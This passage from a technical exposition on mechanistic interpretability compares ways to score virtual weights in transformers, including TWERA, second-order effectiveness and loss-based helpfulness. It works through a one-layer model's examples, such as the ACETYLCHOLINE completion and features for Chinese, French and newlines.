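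Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues also introduced a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = V × E[a_source × a_target] / E[a_target]

Suppose a sample has 1,000 tokens and a target is active on 10 of them, with an activation of 5 each time. Three sources, A, B and C, connect to it, and each has an activation of 8 whenever it is active. Source A has a virtual weight of 2.0 but is active only on tokens where the target is off. Source B has a virtual weight of only 0.1 but is active on all 10 of the target's tokens. For B, the average in the ERA formula is 10 × 8 / 1,000 = 0.08, which gives a score of 0.008. In the TWERA formula, the average product is 10 × 8 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.4 and the target's average activation is 10 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.05.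 Dividing the first by the second gives 8, and multiplying by the virtual weight gives a score of 0.8.

| Source | Virtual weight | Tokens shared with the target | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 10 | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.8 |

The two scores differ when we compare targets that are active at different frequencies. If the target and source B were active on 5 tokens instead of 10, the ERA of their connection would fall by half, but its TWERA would still be 0.8. A connection therefore doesn't get a lower TWERA just because its target is rarely active.

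Both scores take little compute compared with ablating each connection separately. The averages don't depend on V, so a single pass over the text can collect them for every pair. If 88 features are active on a token, only about 3,800 pairs need updating, and a pair whose features are never active together scores zero without any calculation.

When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. The other game-name feature and the ultimate frisbee feature stayed near the top, and many unrelated features dropped out. The researchers concluded that the virtual weights contained useful information that interference had hidden.

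This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because features active on the same tokens usually respond to related things. Any list that favours them will look sensible, even if the virtual weights add little. Ranking the same features by how often they are active together, without V, would show how much of the improvement comes from the weights.

### Where the averages go wrong

Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of this problem. When they compared TWERA with the raw virtual weights, many connections with extremely small weights had high TWERA scores. These weights can't have been exactly zero, because TWERA would then be zero too, but the activation statistics had changed the ranking of connections far more than removing a few large interference weights would have.

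In the table, source B has the same scores as source C even though B's weight is a tenth as large. This may be fair, because B contributes to the target every time the target is active. But a source that was active on all 1,000 tokens, with the same activation of 8 and weight of 0.1, would also have a TWERA of 0.8. Adding 0.8 to the target's input on every token would have the same effect as lowering the target's threshold by 0.8, so this source would not help determine which tokens the target is active on.

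The scores also depend on the text used to measure activations. A connection that the model uses only in French contracts would score zero on a sample of English and computer code. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that TWERA can diverge so much from the virtual weight that the result depends on the dataset. A larger and more varied sample would help, though it couldn't include every input the model will receive.

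Both scores miss inhibition that switches the target off, because they include only tokens on which the target is active. Suppose a target has a threshold of zero, its other inputs add up to 4, and an inhibiting source has an activation of 1. If V is −1, the target's activation falls to 3, and both scores count the connection. If V is −5, the target's input falls to −1, the target switches off, and both scores count nothing on that token. If the source always switches its target off, the connection scores zero, however much text we use.

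Ge and colleagues found an inhibitory connection of this general kind in GPT-2 small. One feature is active inside square brackets. A feature for the opening bracket turns it on, and a feature for the closing bracket suppresses it through an attention head. ERA and TWERA cover only direct paths at one token position, so they would not include this connection. Even a similar average over attention paths would count the connection as zero on tokens where the suppression was complete, although the model uses that suppression to track where the brackets end.

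We can partly correct for this by asking what the target's activation would have been without the connection:

change = activation with the connection − activation without it

In the example with V = −5, the change is 0 − 4 = −4, so the connection no longer scores zero. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses this counterfactual calculation for connections into features. It takes more compute because the change depends on the target's threshold and other inputs. V therefore no longer factors out of the average, and every pair with an active source needs its own calculation. The same study treats ERA and TWERA as approximations to Fisher effectiveness, a measure of how much a connection changes the output probabilities, and finds a version of expected attribution that gives quite similar results. It also suggests that scores like these, which take little compute,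 still need development for larger models.

### Connections between addition features

We can also look at fewer features instead of changing the scores. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on the 10,000 addition prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=" in which both numbers run from 0 to 99. They kept only the features active on at least 10 of these prompts, which left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, and examined the virtual weights between them without reweighting.

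Most of the connections were interpretable, partly because the researchers could plot each feature's activation on a 100 by 100 grid, with one square for each pair of numbers. On this set of problems, the grid completely describes what the feature responds to. Some features respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when it ends in 6. Others, which the researchers call lookup table features, respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9. Features for that combination have positive weights to features for sums ending in 5 and to output tokens that end in 5.

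There is a mathematical reason for the lookup table features. Suppose that the model tried to build a "sum is 5" feature directly from features for the two separate numbers. The feature's input would be a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so the inputs for different problems would have to satisfy

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

For the feature to be active on 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left must be above its threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which do not add up to 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and the virtual weights show lookup table features there.

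The 1,000 features in the check on unused weights also came from addition problems. Many of their largest connections to the rest of the dictionary joined features that were never active together, while the connections among addition features mostly made sense. This suggests that choosing the features on both ends matters more than anything special about addition features. 2,931 features form at most about 4 million pairs, a tiny fraction of those in the full dictionary, so two unrelated features are far less likely to have a large weight by accident somewhere in the set.

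Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 37. They took the features in a late MLP layer that varied most across 100 of these prompts, and examined the virtual weights connecting first-layer features to them through one attention head. The first-layer features with the highest weights responded to two-digit numbers, although such numbers make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

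In both cases, the researchers first chose a narrow task, then used activations to decide which features to include. The result describes how those features interact with each other but leaves out their connections to the rest of the model. Few tasks allow a complete plot of each feature, and labels based only on examples of text can be wrong. Even in addition, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features this way. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded only to numbers ending in 6 and 9. Outside arithmetic, they could see that features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm, but they mostly found the connections between features rather hard to understand.

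### Describing features from their weights

A more modest use of virtual weights is to work out what a single feature responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by choosing features at random and trying to identify them without seeing the text that activates them. In one case, they used attributions on a hidden prompt to find which earlier features mattered, then used their virtual weights to identify them as features for semicolons, opening parentheses, surnames and years such as 1973. They guessed that the chosen feature responds to semicolons inside academic citations, and the text that activates it confirmed this.

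In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated a version of this that needs no dataset. They assume that a connection is meaningful only if its weight is much larger than the others. Their method, WeightLens, selects the tokens whose virtual weights to a feature are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the average, depending on the model. It also selects earlier features, using a threshold of 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens that describe them to the candidates. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature.

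The last step is necessary because selecting connections by size alone keeps too many. If the weights from a layer of 16,000 features followed a normal distribution, about 22 would be more than 3 standard deviations above the average by chance, and a feature in a late layer has connections from many earlier layers. For a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, that responds mainly to insects living on plants, one of the strongest connections came from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Another feature, in layer 20, responds to the word "all", but its highest direct weights were from the tokens "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. One of its strongest connections from an earlier feature was more informative. The earlier feature's highest token weights were from "All", "all" and "ALL", and the connection also appeared in an attribution graph for the prompt "The team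 completed all".

WeightLens found tokens that passed the test for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the Gemma and Llama models, the share fell in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. The researchers used a language model to compare these descriptions with ones based on the text that activates each feature most strongly. The weight-based descriptions were generally as good or better at helping the language model write text that activated the feature, but worse at covering everything the feature responds to. For features with no tokens that passed the test, the text-based descriptions were also poor.

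The single-token test can also reject a connection that is probably real. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and it has a strong connection from a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". None of these words activates the matplotlib feature on its own, so WeightLens drops them. It keeps "receptor", which activates the feature on its own and appears in many of the examples that activate it most strongly. The plotting connection is present in the weights, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that finding out whether it is meaningful requires running the model on text where the words appear in context.

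## Two measures of what a single connection does to the predictions

The most direct way to find out whether a connection matters is to remove it and compare the model's predictions before and after. Turner, Wu and Batson do this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* and take two measurements. Effectiveness is how much the output probabilities change, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, so it is negative when the model predicts better without the connection. Both are measured in nats and averaged over every token in a large body of text, including the many on which the source is inactive and the connection does nothing.

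The model is a one-layer transformer with no normalisation, so each logit is a sum of contributions. If a virtual weight w connects directly to the logit of token j, and its source has activation s on some token, the weight contributes sw to that logit. Removing the weight subtracts sw from that logit and does not change any other.

### Effectiveness

Let p be the model's probabilities with the weight in place and p′ the probabilities without it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two such distributions are:

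KL = sum over all tokens k of p_k × ln(p_k / p′_k)

It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Now let a be the list of amounts that a weight contributes to the logits, with one entry per token. Removing the weight multiplies each p_k by e^(−a_k), and softmax then rescales the results to add up to 1. Putting this into the formula gives

KL = E_p[a] + ln E_p[e^(−a)]

where E_p is an average over tokens, weighted by their probabilities. When a is small, the second term is roughly −E_p[a] + ½Var_p(a). The averages cancel, and half the variance remains. Effectiveness is this estimate, averaged over the text:

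effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, and aᵀFa is the variance in matrix notation.

The cancellation explains why the estimate has to be second-order. The KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero and a first-order estimate would score every change as zero, as *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper uses the same matrix to find which tokens in a prompt most affect a prediction. In tests on six language models, its two scores for the whole distribution, one of them built on F, did better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. This supports effectiveness only indirectly, because the scores ranked input tokens rather than weights.

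For a weight into a single logit, a has one nonzero entry, a_j = sw. The variance of a quantity that equals sw with probability p_j, and otherwise zero, is (sw)² × p_j(1 − p_j). Therefore

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

The factor p_j(1 − p_j) is largest when the token has a probability of one half, and close to zero when the token is nearly certain or nearly impossible. In this case the exact divergence is also easy to calculate:

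KL = p_j × sw + ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw)))

The table compares two weights on a single token of text where their sources are active.

| | Large weight, unlikely token | Smaller weight, plausible token |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit, sw | 3 | 1 |
| Probability with the weight | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Probability without it | 0.00005 | 0.136 |
| Second-order estimate (nats) | 0.0045 | 0.105 |
| Exact KL divergence (nats) | 0.0020 | 0.090 |

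The first weight makes its token about 20 times as likely, but this only raises the token's probability from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000. The second contributes a third as much to its token's logit but changes the predictions more than 40 times as much. A list of the largest virtual weights would rank the first one at the top, even if its token is never plausible when its source is active.

### Helpfulness

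Suppose we remove a weight that contributes sw to logit j. The total that softmax divides by changes by a factor of

r = 1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))

If the next token is something other than j, its logit stays the same and the loss, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, changes by ln r. If the next token is j, its own logit also falls by sw, so the loss changes by sw + ln r. One formula covers both cases:

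helpfulness = E[ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × 1(j is the next token)]

The last factor is 1 when j comes next and 0 when it doesn't. This is the same change in loss, ΔL, that Olah and colleagues used to tell real weights from interference in their toy models.

For the second weight in the table, ln r is about −0.21. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats when j comes next and lowers it by 0.21 when any other token does. If j comes next a fraction q of the time, removing the weight changes the average loss by q − 0.21, so the weight helps only if j follows more than about 21% of the time. This threshold lies between the 13.6% the model would predict without the weight and the 30% it predicts with it. If the true rate is 25%, the model's 30% is too high, but its prediction would be further off without the weight.

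The weight's effectiveness is 0.105 for any value of q. Effectiveness has no sign because its formula uses the model's own probabilities and does not include the token that came next.

### Harm as a form of miscalibration

Subtracting the exact KL divergence from the formula for helpfulness leaves one term:

helpfulness = E[KL] + w × E[s × (1(j is the next token) − p_j)]

The second term measures how wrong the model is about token j when the source is active. A model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a probability of 30% come next 30% of the time. If this holds for j across the contexts where the source is active, with each context weighted by the source's activation, the second term is zero. Helpfulness then equals the KL divergence, which is never negative. In the example, a true rate of 30% gives a helpfulness of 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 nats, the same as the exact divergence in the table.

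A positive logit weight can therefore harm the model only if the model overestimates j when the source is active, and by enough to outweigh the first term. A negative weight can harm it only if the model underestimates j. The same split applies to weights that affect many logits. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) proves that the slope of the loss with respect to the logits is p − q, where q now stands for the true probabilities of all the tokens, and that the curvature is F. Effectiveness depends only on the curvature, while helpfulness also depends on the slope, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the data.

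This makes harmful weights slightly puzzling, because language models are usually well calibrated before any fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains this calibration using the example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by reducing its confidence whenever that confidence is 70%. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this type is left, and assumes that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that if rescaling some of the probabilities would lower the loss, training hasn't reached a local minimum.

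One answer is that a model can be right on average and still be wrong in the contexts where a particular source is active. The other is that training can't adjust one virtual weight independently of the others. Apart from its sign, the average in the second term is the slope of the loss with respect to w. If w were a free parameter and training had converged, that slope would be zero, and no logit weight could be harmful. But the weights are not free in the pentagon or in the model that Turner and colleagues trained, where a token's 4,096 direct weights to the logits all depend on the 256 numbers in its embedding. Correcting one bad weight is therefore not an easy improvement in Nakkiran and colleagues' sense.

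Some of the harm could also come from stopping training early. The model's training loss was still falling at the end, and a longer run might have removed some of the harmful weights.

### Weights into features

A weight that leads to a transcoder feature has no direct effect on the logits. To score it, Turner and colleagues first calculate how much the feature's activation depends on the weight:

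Δf = f − JumpReLU(input − sw)

Here f is the feature's activation with the weight in place. JumpReLU is a version of ReLU that returns zero until its input passes a threshold, then returns the input unchanged. Multiplying Δf by v, the list of the feature's own weights to the logits, gives the effect on each logit, so

effectiveness = ½ E[Δf² × Var_p(v)]

Unlike ERA and TWERA, this score counts inhibition that switches a feature off. If the feature's activation would be 4 without the inhibition, then Δf = −4. If Var_p(v) is 0.02 on that token, the weight's score is ½ × 16 × 0.02 = 0.16 nats.

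The variance of v matters because a feature that raises every plausible token's logit equally doesn't change the predictions. Suppose only two tokens are plausible at a text position, each with probability one half, and a feature adds 2 to both logits. The variance is zero, which is correct. A formula that takes less compute, summing p_j(1 − p_j)v_j² over the tokens separately, gives 2. Turner and colleagues found that this formula tracked helpfulness less well.

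### Weights that set attention

The weights in a head's QK circuit change where the head attends. Attention scores go through a softmax too, so removing a contribution of sw from the score for one position changes the total by a factor of the same form as before:

r = 1 − A(1 − e^(−sw))

A is the share of attention the position receives. If A is 0.5 and sw is 1, then r is about 0.68. Removing the weight lowers the position's share from 0.5 to 0.27, and the other positions divide the remaining 0.73 in the same proportions as before.

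What this does to the logits depends on what the head would take from each position. Let v_k be the effect on the logits if all the attention went to this position, and v̄ the effect of the head's actual mixture. Removing the weight changes the head's direct contribution by

((r − 1) / r) × (v_k − v̄)

which in the example is −0.46 × (v_k − v̄). If the position supplies the same thing as the average of the others, moving attention towards it accomplishes nothing, and the QK weight scores zero however large it is.

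These scores depend on more approximations than the others. The head's output also feeds the transcoder features, and Turner and colleagues assume that removing a QK weight never switches one of these features on or off. They also treat the features' effects on the predictions as independent of each other. If a token appears several times in a passage, the same QK weight acts at each place, and they score each use as though the others were unchanged.

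### The cost of each measure

This small model has about 331 million virtual weights, so ablating each one in turn would take that many runs over the text. Effectiveness avoids this for logit weights in the same way as ERA and TWERA. The average, E[s²p_j(1 − p_j)], does not depend on w, so one pass over the text can collect it for every pair.

Weights into features require a separate calculation for each pair of source and target feature, but only on tokens where the source is active. One pass over about 537 million tokens gave an effectiveness score for every virtual weight in the model.

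Helpfulness also takes little compute per token for weights into logits, because its formula needs no second run of the model. The other weights have no such formula, and measuring the change in loss takes a lot of compute. Even for weights into logits, measuring helpfulness requires a great deal of text, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

The second weight in the table shows how slowly the average can settle. Suppose its token comes next 22% of the time, just above the break-even point. The average benefit is then about 0.01 nats, but each individual result is either +0.79 or −0.21. A 95% confidence interval would typically exclude zero only after about 7,000 tokens with the source active. If the source is active on one token in 100,000, that requires about 700 million tokens of text. The weight's effectiveness score doesn't have this problem, because every use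 adds a positive amount.

The effects are also extremely small when averaged over all text. A model that gave each of the 4,096 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model has a loss of 3.38 on new text. Divided equally among 331 million weights, the improvement is about 0.000000015 nats per weight. Turner and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness only for selected weights, including a random sample of 7,765, using a billion tokens for each estimate in the sample. With that much text, a weight's effect can be statistically significant but negligible, so they also compared the estimates with reference values such as this average improvement per weight.

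### Optimal Brain Damage and its successor

The idea of ranking weights by the curvature of the loss goes back to work on making networks smaller. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to delete the parameters whose removal would raise the error least. Testing each deletion separately took too long, and they doubted the usual shortcut of deleting the smallest ones. They approximated the rise in error instead:

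saliency = ½ h u²

where u is the parameter and h is the second derivative of the error with respect to it. In a transformer, each logit is a linear function of the virtual weights that lead to it, so the second derivative of the loss with respect to one of them is exactly E[s²p_j(1 − p_j)]. Substituting this for h, and w for u, gives the formula for effectiveness.

Le Cun and colleagues needed only one score because they assumed that training had reached a local minimum, where the slope is zero and, under their quadratic approximation, no deletion can lower the error. Not every virtual weight has a slope of zero, for the reason given above, so a second measure is necessary. No edit to the original parameters is equivalent to deleting one virtual weight, because each parameter contributes to many virtual weights.

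Le Cun and colleagues tested their method on a network with 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten postcode digits. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones. The sum of the saliencies predicted the error well until they had removed about 800 parameters, roughly 30%. Beyond that, the prediction became inaccurate, partly because the method ignores how deleting one parameter changes the importance of another.

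Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, concentrated on those interactions, which were too large to ignore in every problem they studied. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the second derivatives for every pair of parameters and adjusts the remaining parameters after each deletion. They tried it on a network with nine weights that had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. In one example, deleting the smallest weight and deleting the one with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage score both ruined the network, and retraining could not repair it. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and kept the error at zero.

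This would be impractical for virtual weights, because a table of second derivatives for every pair among 331 million weights has about 10¹⁷ entries. It would also be less useful, because adjusting the weights is acceptable when making a network smaller, but understanding how a model works requires the connections it already has.

### What single-weight scores can miss

Effectiveness and helpfulness both test one weight with all the others in place, so they have the problem that Hassibi and Stork identified. If two weights from sources that are always active together contribute +1 and −1 to the same logit, each may look important when tested alone, although removing both leaves the logit unchanged.

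Logit weights are ambiguous in another way, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. With only two possible tokens, a source with weights of 1 and 0 has the same effect on the predictions as one with weights of 0 and −1. But all the effectiveness goes to the first token's weight in the first case and to the second token's weight in the second, so a single weight's score depends on where we set zero.

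The second-order estimate can also be wrong for individual weights. For the large weight in the table, it was more than twice the exact value. If that weight's sign is reversed, so that sw is −3, and the token still has a probability of 0.001, the estimate is too low. Removing the weight would raise the probability to about 2%, and the exact KL divergence is 0.016 nats. The estimate is still 0.0045 because it uses the probability after the weight has lowered it. Recomputing activations through the threshold helps with inhibited features but not with inhibited tokens.

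Like ERA and TWERA, both scores depend on the choice of text. Suppose a weight with sw = 1 and p_j = 0.3 is used equally often in two types of document. In one type, token j comes next 40% of the time, and the weight's helpfulness is 0.19 nats per use. In the other, j comes next 5% of the time, and the helpfulness is −0.16. The average of about 0.015 hides both effects, and its sign could change with a different mixture of documents.

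A more general objection comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same outputs. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that a neural network's loss is not approximately quadratic near its minima, so measures based on curvature or Fisher information can fail. They compare two loss functions of two parameters, w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴. The second has no curvature at the origin, so a quadratic approximation would imply that the parameters don't matter, but the loss rises if both move away from zero.

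They instead measure how quickly the region of low loss shrinks as the permitted loss decreases. Halving the permitted loss halves the area of that region for the first function, but reduces it by only about 16% for the second. The local learning coefficient is the exponent that describes this rate, and it equals 1 for the first function and ¼ for the second.

Some evidence suggests that this matters in language models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that those with larger estimated coefficients tended to be harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. They consider it weakly justified in theory to judge a network's effective size from its curvature.

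The toy model of superposition is less of a problem for curvature. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives the coefficients for a version with six features in two dimensions. A solution with five features in a pentagon has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon of all six has a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. For these solutions, though, the coefficient is half the number of directions in which the parameters cannot move freely.

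The objection also has less force against the score of a single logit weight. The curvature with respect to that weight is positive if its source is ever active, so the flat case that Lau and colleagues describe cannot arise. The objection applies more to conclusions about many weights together, such as how many independent connections a model needs. Turner and colleagues accept that effectiveness relies on the quadratic approximation that the local learning coefficient was meant to correct, and they don't claim that either of their measures captures the geometry that singular learning theory studies.

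## Large, effective and helpful weights compared in a one-layer transformer

The transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has one layer, about 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The layer has four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons, and the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. Turner and colleagues trained the model on 98 million tokens from documents labelled as English or computer code.

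The model has a single layer so that most connections start or end at a token or a logit, which anyone can read without having to extract it from superposition. If a large weight from a token to a logit makes no sense, a faulty dictionary of features can't be why. The model also has no normalisation or bias terms, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

The MLP still needs a dictionary, so a transcoder with 4,096 features, four for each neuron, replaces it. The transcoder doesn't match the MLP exactly, so Turner and colleagues calculate the difference between their outputs on every token, convert it to logits with the unembedding matrix, and add it back. With this correction, the virtual weights reproduce the model's predictions exactly. The correction doesn't belong to any one weight, so it gets no score, and the results leave out any useful computation it contains. It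 doesn't change the effectiveness of a direct weight from a token to a logit, because that depends only on the weight, how often the token occurs, and the probabilities that the original model gives to the target.

### Six families of virtual weights

The model accepts passages of up to 1,024 tokens. At each point in a passage, its input combines one of 4,096 tokens with one of 1,024 positions, for a total of 5,120 possible sources. In the family names below, "Tokens" includes the positions. E is the table of token and position embeddings, and U is the unembedding matrix.

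| Family | Product of matrices | Size | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | E and U | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Tokens→Features | E and the transcoder's encoder | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Features→Logits | the transcoder's decoder and U | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | E, a head's OV matrix and U | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | E, a head's OV matrix and the encoder | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
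| QK | E, a head's QK matrix and E again | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
| Total | | | 331,350,016 |

A token's logit is the sum of three parts. The first is the sum of its direct weights from the current token and position. The second is the sum of its OV weights from the tokens and positions each head attends to, each multiplied by its share of that head's attention. The third is the sum of its weights from the active features, each multiplied by that feature's activation. The features get their inputs from the current token and from attention in the same way, and the QK weights determine where each head attends.

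This is more than 100 times as many weights as the model has parameters. The matrices in the table, including the transcoder's, contain fewer than 5 million numbers in total, so the 331 million virtual weights can't all be independent. The three families that involve attention are the most compressed, because each head passes everything through 64 dimensions.

### How the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE

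Turner and colleagues took their first example from an academic paper in the training text, one of several with titles in capitals. The example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. When the text so far ends in the token "IN", the model correctly predicts that the word's last token is "E".

They split this prediction into three paths: directly from the current token and position, through attention, and through the MLP. The direct path adds most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three. For example, a token that received 2 from each path would total 6 and beat a token that received 4 from one path and nothing from the others.

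Several of these contributions look like mistakes. ACETYLCHOLINATION isn't a real technical term, and "ely" is in lower case although the word so far is in capitals. But a connection that is wrong here could be useful in other contexts, so one prediction isn't enough to identify an interference weight.

The direct weights from "IN" are a clearer example. The largest leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Because this weight is positive, it can only take probability away from the correct next token, so it raises the loss whenever it has any effect. (The direct path as a whole adds most to " Mrs" because it also includes the weights from the current position.)

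The weight from "IN" to "utions" is the largest of the weights from "IN", but it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective of them. The gap comes from the probability of the target. Other paths lower the logit for "utions" so far that the direct weight hardly changes the final prediction. How often the source is active can't explain the gap, because all these weights have the same source.

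This also helps explain how the weight could remain after training. The model already gives "utions" a probability close to zero, so changing the weight would hardly lower the loss. The embedding of "IN" also has to support all the token's useful connections.

Turner and colleagues attribute the weight to superposition because nothing would make it large if training could set each virtual weight separately. They did not trace which useful connections produced it. To their knowledge, no one had previously demonstrated an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. Olah and colleagues mention that Hoagy Cunningham looked into similar questions in a realistic setting in early 2024, but that work remains unpublished.

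When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped from the top. "T" came first and "E" second, correctly, since "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top tokens were also in capitals and could plausibly continue a word. Sorting by helpfulness gave much the same list at the top. The researchers could also remove the strange connections by keeping the weights sorted by size and hiding those below a certain effectiveness or helpfulness.

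Across all the direct weights from "IN", size is a poor predictor of which ones help. The median weight is about a third as large as the largest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Effectiveness depends on the square of the weight, so a threefold difference in size accounts for a factor of only nine. Most of the rest must come from how plausible the target tokens are. Effectiveness varies by about ten orders of magnitude with no gap in the distribution, so any cutoff between effective and ineffective weights is arbitrary.

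### Features for Chinese, French and newlines

One of the transcoder's features responds to Chinese text, some of which evidently appears in documents labelled as English or code. The feature's largest weights connect it to the Chinese full stop and to tokens such as the byte pairs "e5 ae" and "e4 bb". The vocabulary of 4,096 tokens is too small to include most Chinese characters, so the tokenizer breaks them into bytes, and many common characters begin with these pairs. The strongest negative weights connect the feature to tokens in the Latin alphabet, such as " European" and " fran".

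These large weights are also very helpful. Sorting them by effectiveness barely changes the list, which still consists of the first bytes of Chinese characters. This is probably because the feature is active in text where few kinds of token can come next, and its large weights lead to those tokens. The feature resembles the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023, whose highest logit weights led to Arabic characters. Someone who looked only at features like these could reasonably conclude that virtual weights are easy to read.

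A feature for the ends of words in European languages, mainly French, gives the opposite impression. Its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script, and they are ineffective and harmful. As with "utions", a large weight to a token that almost never comes next does little harm to the model's predictions.

Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list. Most of the highly effective weights help, but the most harmful ones are mixed in with them. Effectiveness has no sign, so it can't filter out a weight that makes the model overestimate a plausible token. Such a weight is also likely to look less suspicious than a connection from French to Arabic, so we'd need to measure its helpfulness to find it.

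For a third feature, the difficulty is in its incoming weights. The feature is strongly active only on newline tokens and weakly active on some other whitespace. Its 50 strongest activations all come from blocks of repeated declarations in code, such as member lists in a Java or C# class. It predicts more newlines and whitespace.

The direct weights into this feature don't seem to fit that description. The largest positive weights come from positions in the passage, while the weight from the newline token is positive but weak. The strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens, including some on which the feature is active. Going by the size of the weights, we might conclude that the feature mostly tracks position.

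But position also affects the feature through attention, and this contribution nearly cancels the direct one. Turner and colleagues compared the two at every position in 271 passages. When the direct contribution was higher by 1, the contribution through attention was lower by about 0.99 on average, and this relationship accounted for 91% of the variation. The sum of the two contributions was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30% of the amount needed to activate the feature. The large position weights therefore have little effect on when the feature is active.

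The most effective and helpful direct weights are those from the newline and whitespace tokens. They make sense once we include the input from other tokens through attention. Newlines and whitespace attend to similar pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. The direct weight determines how much of this input is enough to activate the feature. Suppose the feature activates when its total input reaches 3, and attention supplies 4. A newline with a direct weight of 0.1 brings the total to 4.1, so the feature is active. A whitespace token with a direct weight of −2 brings the total to 2, so the feature is inactive.

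Attention thus indicates that the text is the right kind of code, and the negative weights restrict the feature mostly to newlines. Effectiveness counts this inhibition, much of which ERA and TWERA would miss. Still, the scores only pointed to the important weights, so the researchers also had to examine the feature's other inputs to learn what those weights do.

They don't describe a QK weight in the same detail, but report that the families leading to attention or features show the same patterns as those leading to logits. Their weights are generally less effective and less helpful.

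### A sample of 1,111 weights

Turner and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate different relationships between size, effectiveness and helpfulness, so the examples can't show how common each relationship is. To look at the model as a whole, they sampled 1,111 weights from the six families and measured each one's helpfulness over a billion tokens, about ten times as many as they had used for training.

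A simple random sample would have contained almost none of the most effective weights. The weights were therefore ranked by effectiveness and sampled about equally from each tenfold range of ranks, with about as many from ranks 1,000 to 10,000 as from ranks 10,000 to 100,000. The sample covers the top of the ranking well, but its proportions don't match those of the whole model.

The least effective weights had a helpfulness close to zero, as expected. Among moderately effective weights, some helped the model and others harmed it, and effectiveness couldn't distinguish the two. The most effective weights in the sample were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample.

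This is consistent with the French feature having harmful weights among its most effective ones, because a weight can rank near the top for one feature and still fall in the middle range for its family. Each feature has only 4,096 weights to the logits, while the whole Features→Logits family has nearly 17 million.

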